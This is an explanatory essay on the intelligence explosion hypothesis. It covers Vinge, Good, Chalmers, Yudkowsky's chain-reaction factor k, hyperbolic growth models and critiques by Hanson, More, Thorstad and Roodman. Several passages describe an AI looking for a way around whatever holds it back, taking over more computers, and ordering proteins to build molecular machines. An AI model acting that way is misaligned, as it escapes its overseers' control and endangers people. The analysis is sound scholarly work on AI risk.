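Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window he based largely on the hardware trend. He saw four routes to such intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. He also reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Counted from the workshop, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's window.

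A minority at the workshop believed that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Closing that gap would take 66 years at one doubling every two years. Vinge thought that in this case the singularity might never happen, because chip design would become too complex to automate and the hardware curve would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He used the curve to get a date, but he thought it would continue only if machines took over more and more of the design work.

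The essay also describes an intelligence explosion. Vinge quotes Good's 1965 description of machines that design better machines and says Good "has captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge expects greater-than-human intelligence to make progress much faster, including progress in creating still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century. But he argues that Good didn't take the idea far enough, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

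The three ideas mostly cover different periods. Accelerating change leads up to the first superhuman mind, the intelligence explosion starts there, and the event horizon limits what people living before that point can predict about what follows. The intelligence explosion and the event horizon both concern the period after that point. Vinge was confident that progress would then be fast and that minds would keep getting smarter, but he wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity.

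### Before and after

In notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) kept his window of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity and asked whether people had learned anything in the meantime. He thought they had learned nothing about the world after the singularity, because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He wrote that the run-up to it "should be a more tractable question", and he answered that one "maybe 'yes'".

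This difference follows from Vinge's general view. Until the first superhuman mind arrives, people are still doing the work, so models of a human world still apply and lead to claims that people can check. In 2010 he noted that supercomputers had reached a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second, which seemed to keep hardware on Moravec's track. He also told his audience to watch machine translation and self-driving cars over the next few years. He had been listing such signs since 1993, when he expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of jobs. In 1998 he added that the singularity was probably on its way if the builders of very powerful systems turned from conventional software engineering to methods resembling biology, and neural networks have since become the dominant approach in AI.

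He also looked for signs of failure. In the 2005 talk, he considered whether software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential gains in hardware would then produce only linear gains in software. Large software projects would fail, and demand for faster hardware would fall behind Moore's Law.

However, studying the run-up is of little use if there is almost no run-up to study. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. In 2005 he still thought it plausible, perhaps likely, that the transition would take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors.

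A slow transition might weaken this limit on prediction. In the 2010 notes, Vinge describes the hope of people who want to amplify human intelligence that, if they keep getting smarter themselves, the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". They hope to make line 3 of the Deep Blue argument false by keeping level with the smartest minds around. Vinge allowed that amplification could proceed gradually, but he did not think an abrupt, extreme form would be especially safe, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded".

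## Intelligence explosion: minds that improve minds

Vinge took his idea of a runaway from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design an even better one, and an explosion would "clearly occur". Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

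The version people usually quote came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

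Much of this follows from the definition, but a machine may design better than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers closes this gap by supposing that people designed the first machine. That machine is then, at best, the most intelligent one people can design. Because it designs better than people do, it could design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent each machine would be or how long each would take to build.

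### From AI to AI++

Chalmers turns Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises, using his terms for human-level AI, AI beyond the most intelligent human (AI+) and superintelligence (AI++):

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative and thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

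For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. The second premise requires that people build the first AI using a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce geniuses by getting better at it. Emulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more exact copy would not be smarter. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is more promising because people can improve the learning algorithm.

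The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still finds the thesis plausible because small differences between designers can matter a lot. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

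A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a ban on research, and a decision by AI+ systems that creating successors is not in their interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation to create such systems, or a motivation not to. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

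He deliberately does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater. If he did, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because if they set in early enough, the third premise is false.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers responds by basing the argument on any ability that helps create more of itself. His main example is programming, since a good enough programmer could write a program that programs even better. How much this matters outside programming depends on which other abilities improve along with it. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would improve than the capacity to be happy.

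Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the intelligence explosion school's strong claim. Chalmers would still be right if superintelligence arrived thirty years after AI+ through steady improvements. Yudkowsky adds a comparison with nuclear physics to argue for a rapid ascent.

### The factor k

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons in the next generation that result from each neutron in this one. In the 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to improvements in intelligence, each of which triggers k further improvements of similar size. Starting from a single improvement, the total is

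1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.9, the first improvement leads to nine more, for a total of ten, and the process stops. If k is exactly 1, every generation brings one more improvement, forever. If k is 1.001, the process also never stops, but after 1,000 generations, a generation is only about 2.7 times as large as the first. If k is 2, a generation is over a thousand times as large as the first after ten generations.

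A k above 1 therefore keeps the process going but doesn't necessarily make it fast. Speed also depends on how long a generation lasts. When k is 1.001, the number of improvements doubles every 693 generations. Each doubling takes about seven centuries if a generation lasts a year, and less than 12 minutes if it lasts a second.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with Chicago Pile-1, the stack of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team produced the first human-made critical chain reaction, on 2 December 1942. Its k was 1.0006, and the intensity of the reaction doubled every two minutes. It had risen about 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

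The rise was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from the decay of fission products, some seconds after the atoms had split. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky says that if the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The whole rise would have taken a second and a half.

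Engineers relied on this delay. According to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified Los Alamos report, the first reactors were easy to control because they depended partly on delayed neutrons. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the difference between a working reactor and an explosion at only 0.65 percent.

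The strong claim therefore depends on its second part, that progress will move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would have made about 10^12 remarks. The comparison shows that a computer has room for very long chains of thought, but not how quickly an AI would have ideas, because a processor step is much simpler than a remark.

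Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy. Unlike uranium bricks, which will not push a control rod back out, an AI may look for a way around whatever holds it back. He uses k to separate three possible outcomes. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". A k slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for a k well above 1 with short generations, as in a bomb.

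### Doublings that add up to four years

An AI can also get faster without getting smarter, which is why Chalmers treats the speed explosion as independent of the intelligence explosion. Either is easy to imagine alone. If people with brain implants designed better implants, but each new model needed twenty years of medical trials, intelligence would keep rising slowly. A pure speed explosion would produce only very fast human-level minds, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

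Yudkowsky defended the pure speed explosion on the Extropians' mailing list when he was seventeen. Hanson had objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each step. In a message of 16 November, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that extra smartness was unnecessary and that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". If every doubling takes the machines two years of their own, subjective time, the calendar times add up to

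2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the computers are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The tenth doubling ends a day and a half before the four years are up, and the twentieth takes two minutes. At the end of each doubling, the speed after t years is

speed = 4/(4 − t)

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does.

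Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years. The second point is more damaging to a pure speed explosion, because two years of progress in chips includes the time it takes to build factories, and designers who think faster don't speed up construction. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, and thought an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chips.

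A day after Hanson's reply, Yudkowsky announced a web essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which contains the four-year series and his forecast for 2021. He said it was meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. So at seventeen Yudkowsky had combined a dated forecast, a runaway and an event horizon in one essay, the kind of "Singularity paste" that annoyed him in 2007.

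Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but the driving force there is more researchers, not faster ones. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

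dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation means that a given budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that twice as many researchers make computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff sets A so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the c², the community's capacity grows to infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. With ten times the budget it takes between four and five years, and with a tenth of the budget, a little over 21. The budget has surprisingly little effect because most of the growth comes from the falling price. Solomonoff expected hardware to be cheap enough for this growth to start around 2025, which puts his "infinity point" around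 2036 if the software is ready.

Twice as many researchers would probably not make progress twice as fast. Yudkowsky points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips in half the time, since many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Solomonoff thought machines might do better than people because the parts of one large machine could share all their information, while human colleagues have to talk to each other.

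Neither calculation can hold all the way to the end. Solomonoff says that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he settles for a community at least 100 times as large. Chalmers notes that finite energy would stop the process even without the limits set by relativity and quantum mechanics.

But physical limits mainly affect how far the process goes, not how soon it gets there. If physics capped computers at a million times their starting speed, Yudkowsky's series would reach that cap two minutes before the four years were up. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares taking comfort in limits to thinking a bullet is harmless because its speed is finite.

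### A surge or a break

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come, but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly or transform the world overnight. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves much smarter. A very fast AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with enormous improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

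His point about experiments has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a tenth of the two years behind each doubling consists of work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as construction or testing. Yudkowsky's series then changes as follows:

| Doubling | If all the work speeds up | If a tenth of it never does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 13 months |
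| Third | 6 months | 8 months |
| Fifth | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Tenth | 1.4 days | 2.4 months |

The infinity disappears, because the doubling time settles at 2.4 months after a few rounds and growth is exponential from then on. More is right that there would be no break in the mathematical sense, but there would be quite a surge, with 32 doublings in ten years instead of the five that human engineers would have managed. If half of the work could not be shortened, however, the doubling time would settle at a year, only twice as fast as before. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the work cannot be shortened.

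Yudkowsky grants that slow instruments could act as "metaphorical delayed neutrons", and he looks for evidence in laboratories' working hours. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so equipment limits their progress. Most other laboratories close at night, which suggests that their progress depends more on the researchers' thinking. But this evidence comes from laboratories with human researchers. If the researchers thought a thousand times faster, those in nearly every laboratory would be waiting for their equipment.

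His other reply is that an AI could take a shortcut. It could first rewrite its own software and take over more computers, neither of which requires a factory. Once it could predict how proteins fold, it could order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular machines. Yudkowsky thought that if predicting protein structures was a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that the shortcut would take longer than he thought, though it doesn't refute him, because he had a far more capable AI in mind.

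Good's side has a better answer to More's point about people. An AI could use what it learns to improve its own mind. Human scientists cannot enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms their brains use, so they have had to put what they learned into books, tools and institutions.

More's point about institutions is also only a partial answer to the strong claim, which is about how fast minds improve. A superintelligence could exist on a company's servers long before other companies had reorganised around it. Slow institutions would delay its effects on the world more than its creation, unless its improvement depended on their help. In his reply to More, Vinge still expected an extremely fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

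### The shape of the ascent

The words "not necessarily" in the strong claim allow for a smooth exponential ascent, and Yudkowsky's own comparison, a nuclear chain reaction, is an example. With a constant k and a constant generation time, a chain reaction's growth is exactly exponential, and Chicago Pile-1 doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. Fermi had announced beforehand that the trace would climb without levelling off. He knew this from his understanding of neutrons and could not have learned it by extending the earlier readings, which had levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further.

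The path could also be very uneven. In a comment on his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that a process applied to itself "can bottleneck for a billion years". His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler run on its own code becomes faster, but it finds no better optimizations than before, so running it on itself again achieves nothing.

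By December 2008 he had gone further than "not necessarily". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively). He considered anything resembling human-scale progress extremely unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable if moderate growth requires k to stay barely above 1, since k could easily be a little lower or a lot higher. But the fixed delays in More's objection produce moderate growth without k having to stay in that narrow range, because each doubling still takes at least as long as the part of the work that cannot be hurried, however fast the thinking becomes.

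## Can self-improvement produce a smooth curve?

Kurzweil expects machines that design better machines to continue the existing exponential curve, while Yudkowsky expects them to far exceed it. One short equation can describe both futures, depending on the value of a single parameter.

### The feedback exponent

Let x be capability, for instance the speed of the best computers, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its present level:

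dx/dt = c · x^p

The constant c sets the pace at the start. The feedback exponent, p, measures how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and x rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the yearly gain. If p is 2, doubling capability quadruples it.

If x starts at 1, the solution for p = 1 is the ordinary exponential, x = e^(ct). For any other p it is

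x = [1 + (1 − p) · c · t]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and x grows forever, though by a smaller percentage each year. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and the power outside it is negative, so x grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity after 1/(c(p − 1)) years. For any p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p = 2, each takes half as long, which gives the series that Yudkowsky summed to four years.

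The table sets c at 0.693 per year, so that the exponential doubles exactly once a year.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | x after 2 years | x after 5 years | x after 10 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.4 | 70 | 134,000 | 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 10.6 | – | – | 2.9 years |

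A feedback loop can therefore produce an exact exponential, but only if p stays at exactly 1. Kurzweil's first model from 2001, in which knowledge improves computers and computers add to knowledge, is this case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that economists' models of explosive growth depend on a knife-edge condition: if the exponent is slightly below 1, the growth rate declines, and if it is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity in finite time. The objection applies at least as much to a steady exponential, which needs something to keep p at 1.

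All four curves are also smooth. Even with p = 1.5, x has no jump or corner before it reaches infinity. So a self-improving process can follow a smooth curve whatever its exponent p, but its doubling time stays fixed only if p is 1.

A forecaster would have trouble telling from early data whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. After one year, x is 2 if p is 1 and 2.05 if p is 1.1, and few measurements of technology are accurate to 2.5 percent. After ten years, x is 131 times as large if p is 1.1 as it would be if p were 1. Even a forecaster who knew that growth was hyperbolic, and knew c exactly, could be wrong by more than fourteen years about when x becomes infinite. If p is 1.05 instead of 1.1, x after two years is 4.2 instead of 4.4, but it becomes infinite after 28.9 years instead of 14.4.

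### Researchers who run on the chips

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recounts questioning Kurzweil about one of his graphs the first time they were in a room together. The graph showed $1,000 computers matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend Moore's Law past the point where minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep Moore's Law going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to solve problems. Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer he gave on the spot.

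Yudkowsky's own argument starts with human researchers, who think at a constant speed and, he supposes, double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the researchers are instead programs running on those chips, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the series he wrote down at seventeen. These times add up to three years.

In terms of the equation, chip speed grows exponentially in the researchers' own time, so p is 1 on their clock. Once they run on the chips, their clock ticks x times as fast as the calendar, which multiplies the right-hand side by x:

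dx/dt = c · x · x = c · x²

Moving the researchers onto the chips adds one to the exponent. (Yudkowsky writes the equation as y′ = e^y, which is correct if y is the researchers' subjective time. His wording suggests that y is computer speed.)

Yudkowsky claims only that the new curve should rise well above the old one. He does not believe in the three years, or even that the real curve would be roughly hyperbolic before it met physical limits. He supports his claim by running the argument in reverse. If chips get harder to improve so quickly that p stays at or below 1 even when the researchers run on them, then the exponent for researchers at constant speed, which is p minus one, must have been zero or less. Human engineers should therefore have achieved a straight line at best, but they achieved an exponential. Such a difficulty curve, Yudkowsky writes, "falsely retrodicts" the past. Chips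 could become much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research, but he would regard that as a miraculous coincidence.

A sceptic can object that anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured "difficulty". Yudkowsky connects this objection to what psychologists call the outside view. People predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each step, because detailed plans make them optimistic. Hanson, the main defender of the outside view in this debate, warned that new abstractions are far too easy to invent. He wanted people to show that an abstraction worked on familiar cases before they applied it to distant ones.

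On the other side, Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas. The Phillips curve, a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment, held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped trying to restrain inflation in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists could not use such a curve to predict the effects of a new policy unless they understood the behaviour behind the curve.

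Lucas's point seems more relevant here. The outside view works best when the new case resembles the old ones, but a chip industry whose engineers think a thousand times faster is not much like Intel in 1990. Even the straightness of Moore's Law may be weak evidence about the underlying difficulty. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep pace with industry expectations, although he knows of no easy way to check.

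His argument therefore challenges the fixed doubling time, not smoothness, since the curve with p = 2 is as smooth as the others. But the reversed version has a weak premise. The engineers' brains did not get faster, but the number of engineers rose a great deal, which may explain part of the exponential growth.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Hanson described an engineer that keeps making itself 1 percent smarter. If each 1 percent is as hard to gain as the last, a smarter engineer gains it sooner, and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. Hanson thought each gain would instead get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because the design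 work also became harder.

Hanson pressed the point in a message to the mailing list on 7 September 1998. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors driving it get faster, and objected that the record of economic growth contradicts this. Growth rates rose greatly over a hundred thousand years, though human brains got no faster. Over the last century, growth rates hardly changed even though computers became enormously faster.

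His evidence about computers is about people using better tools. If a computer instantly does a third of an engineer's work, the engineer finishes in two-thirds of the time, and improving the computer further won't help unless it takes over more of the work. This limit is compatible with rapid acceleration once machines do all the thinking. His evidence about the distant past shows that growth can accelerate without faster brains, but not that faster brains would make no difference.

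In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) later measured how much harder the work became by comparing the growth of various industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and research productivity was falling. By the time of the study, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

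That sounds like bad news for a runaway, but the equation shows that it matters how fast the difficulty rises compared with capability. From 1971 to 2014, the period behind the figure, density doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise spread over that many doublings means that each one took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the researchers run on the chips, however, each doubling of chip speed gives them 100 percent more research per year. Each doubling would then take 57 percent as long as the last:

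2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … ≈ 4.7 years

If difficulty did not rise, the same series would add up to four years. The diminishing returns in Moore's Law therefore delay the infinity by about eight months and lower p from 2 to about 1.8. This calculation assumes that chip speed rises in step with density, and it leaves out factories and experiments that more thinking cannot speed up. But it fixes the weak premise in Yudkowsky's reversed argument, which still holds with a slightly lower exponent.

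The calculation also applies to Kurzweil's suggestion that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate that machines become better at improving them. For the doubling time to stay constant, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the one before. If that had been true all along, the industry would have needed about three million times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Carl Shulman, whom Yudkowsky cites, made a similar argument when he pointed out that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

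### Thorstad's pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder. He argues that AI researchers would face the same growing difficulty as human ones, because it "is a feature of problems, not agents". He also warns that even a small fall in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

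The difficulty of research compounds, but so does the supply of research. If difficulty rises 14 percent with each doubling of chip speed, the work becomes about 15 times as hard over 20 doublings, while researchers who run on the chips become a million times as fast. Thorstad defines research productivity as what a fixed amount of research achieves, but in a feedback loop the amount grows. He also concedes that some models of explosive growth include falling productivity.

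His argument is stronger when he turns to other fields, because AI research may not be as productive as chip design. Between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60 percent after inflation, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Research productivity therefore nearly halved while yields rose by much less than a factor of two. If making an AI more capable is like getting more wheat from a field, each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, p is below 1, and the explosion fizzles out. His figures for medicine show an even steeper decline, from over forty new drugs approved by American regulators per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. That comparison is harder to use because new drugs don't help researchers discover more drugs, so medicine lacks the feedback that self-improvement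 depends on.

The exponent for AI research is thus an empirical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the existing evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but on balance favourable to acceleration.

Each doubling of the number of researchers may also speed up progress less than the last. The usual models assume that every doubling speeds it up by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because a project can be split into only so many useful tasks that people or programs can do at the same time. The essay still concludes that automated research will probably produce an explosion, though perhaps a later one. The objection applies more to adding minds than to speeding them up, because a faster mind also finishes sooner the steps that must be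 done in order. Yudkowsky likewise ranks the returns from more minds lowest, those from larger or faster minds higher, and those from better-designed minds highest.

Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. Transistor counts increased by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

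Whether growth in ability counts as linear or exponential can depend partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithmic. At any level of play, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against its original version grow exponentially. Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove a hyperbolic blow-up, however, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

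Chess also improved through better programs. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. So hardware trends alone understate how quickly a field can progress when people also improve the algorithms.

Most importantly, sublinear gains limit only how much smarter a machine becomes, and computing power can help research in other ways. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same program or, in favourable cases, run the same program twice as fast. Thorstad's argument shows that the self-improvement loop would stop only if extra copies and extra speed are also of little use. That could be true if the remaining problems need minds of a different quality, but the figures for chess and weather don't show that it is. *What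 remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophers' criticism, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement on a scale that matters for safety is still credible.

### New modes of growth

Hanson doubted runaway self-improvement, but he did not expect steady growth. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he predicted that within the next 50 years or so the world economy might switch from doubling every 15 years to doubling in between one month and four years. He based this on past data alone and assumed nothing about machines that redesign themselves.

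In September 1998, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* modelled world production since two million BC as a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing much faster than the one before. The simplest version adds them together, so the faster ones are present from the beginning but at first are too small to notice.

Suppose the present economy doubles every 15 years and a new sector, one-millionth of its size, doubles every month. After ten months the new sector is still only a tenth of a percent of the old economy, small enough to overlook in the statistics. After 20 months it is about as large as everything else together, and a year later the old economy is a negligible share of the total. Total output follows a smooth curve throughout, because it is the sum of two smooth curves, but anyone who extrapolated from the first ten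 months would have missed this change.

History offers few transitions, which limits the method. Even in a 2008 blog post that also counted the appearance of animal brains and of humans, Hanson had only about four. By then he put the new doubling time at between a week and a month, and he pictured the next mode as an economy of software copies of human brains. Yudkowsky objected that copying human-level minds leaves out nearly everything interesting, since it only adds more workers, none of them faster, larger or better designed. Both men expected the old doubling time to end, but they disagreed about how far past data could show what would replace it.

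### The Friday when population became infinite

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. The best-known forecast of this kind is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to the feedback equation with an exponent above 1 and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth slowed as richer people started to have fewer children, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection in which population flattens out at around 11 billion by 2100.

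In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied the same equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He added random shocks, so that an epidemic or a change of climate could delay an invention by centuries, and estimated the model from figures going back to 10,000 BC. The estimated exponent was 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output should take about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

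The model fits the historical figures well overall, but it did not predict two important episodes, the industrial revolution and the slow, steady growth of recent decades. Under the equation without shocks, an economy on course to become infinite in 2047 should have taken about 13 years for its last doubling before 2019, but the real economy took 19. The fit is also sensitive to the measure of output. When Roodman used output per person instead of total output, the median simulation exploded by 6600 BC.

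Roodman does not expect infinite output. The equation assumes that the economy turns its gains into further growth instantly and in infinitely small steps, which may be harmless at a growth rate of 1 percent a year but not at 1 percent an hour. It also leaves out the natural resources that production uses up. When he added these to a related model, output rose rapidly, then crashed to zero as the resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. If growth takes off, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

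Bloom and colleagues found that returns to research are falling. Roodman answers that growth can still accelerate if higher output also pays for more of the other inputs to production. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how this fits the record. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the population must grow steadily just to keep economic growth steady, so it is unsurprising that growth has not accelerated since 1880. For most of history, though, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. This feedback loop could make growth faster than exponential, but it broke when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families.

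AI might restore the feedback loop, because higher output can buy more computers even if it no longer leads to more children. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that economists' standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for workers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, this happens within six years if machines take over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

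### A bend between two straight lines

The equation keeps p constant, but in a real process p would probably change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that changes twice. While people do the research, progress is exponential at a human pace. As machines take over, each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last, and growth is faster than exponential. But there is probably a minimum time needed to build a new generation, and as the process approaches it, growth settles into a second exponential at a machine's pace. Physical limits eventually end that growth too.

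The earlier example, in which faster thinking speeds up all but a tenth of the work behind each doubling, follows this pattern. On a logarithmic scale, its curve starts as a straight line, bends upward, and then becomes a straight line ten times as steep.

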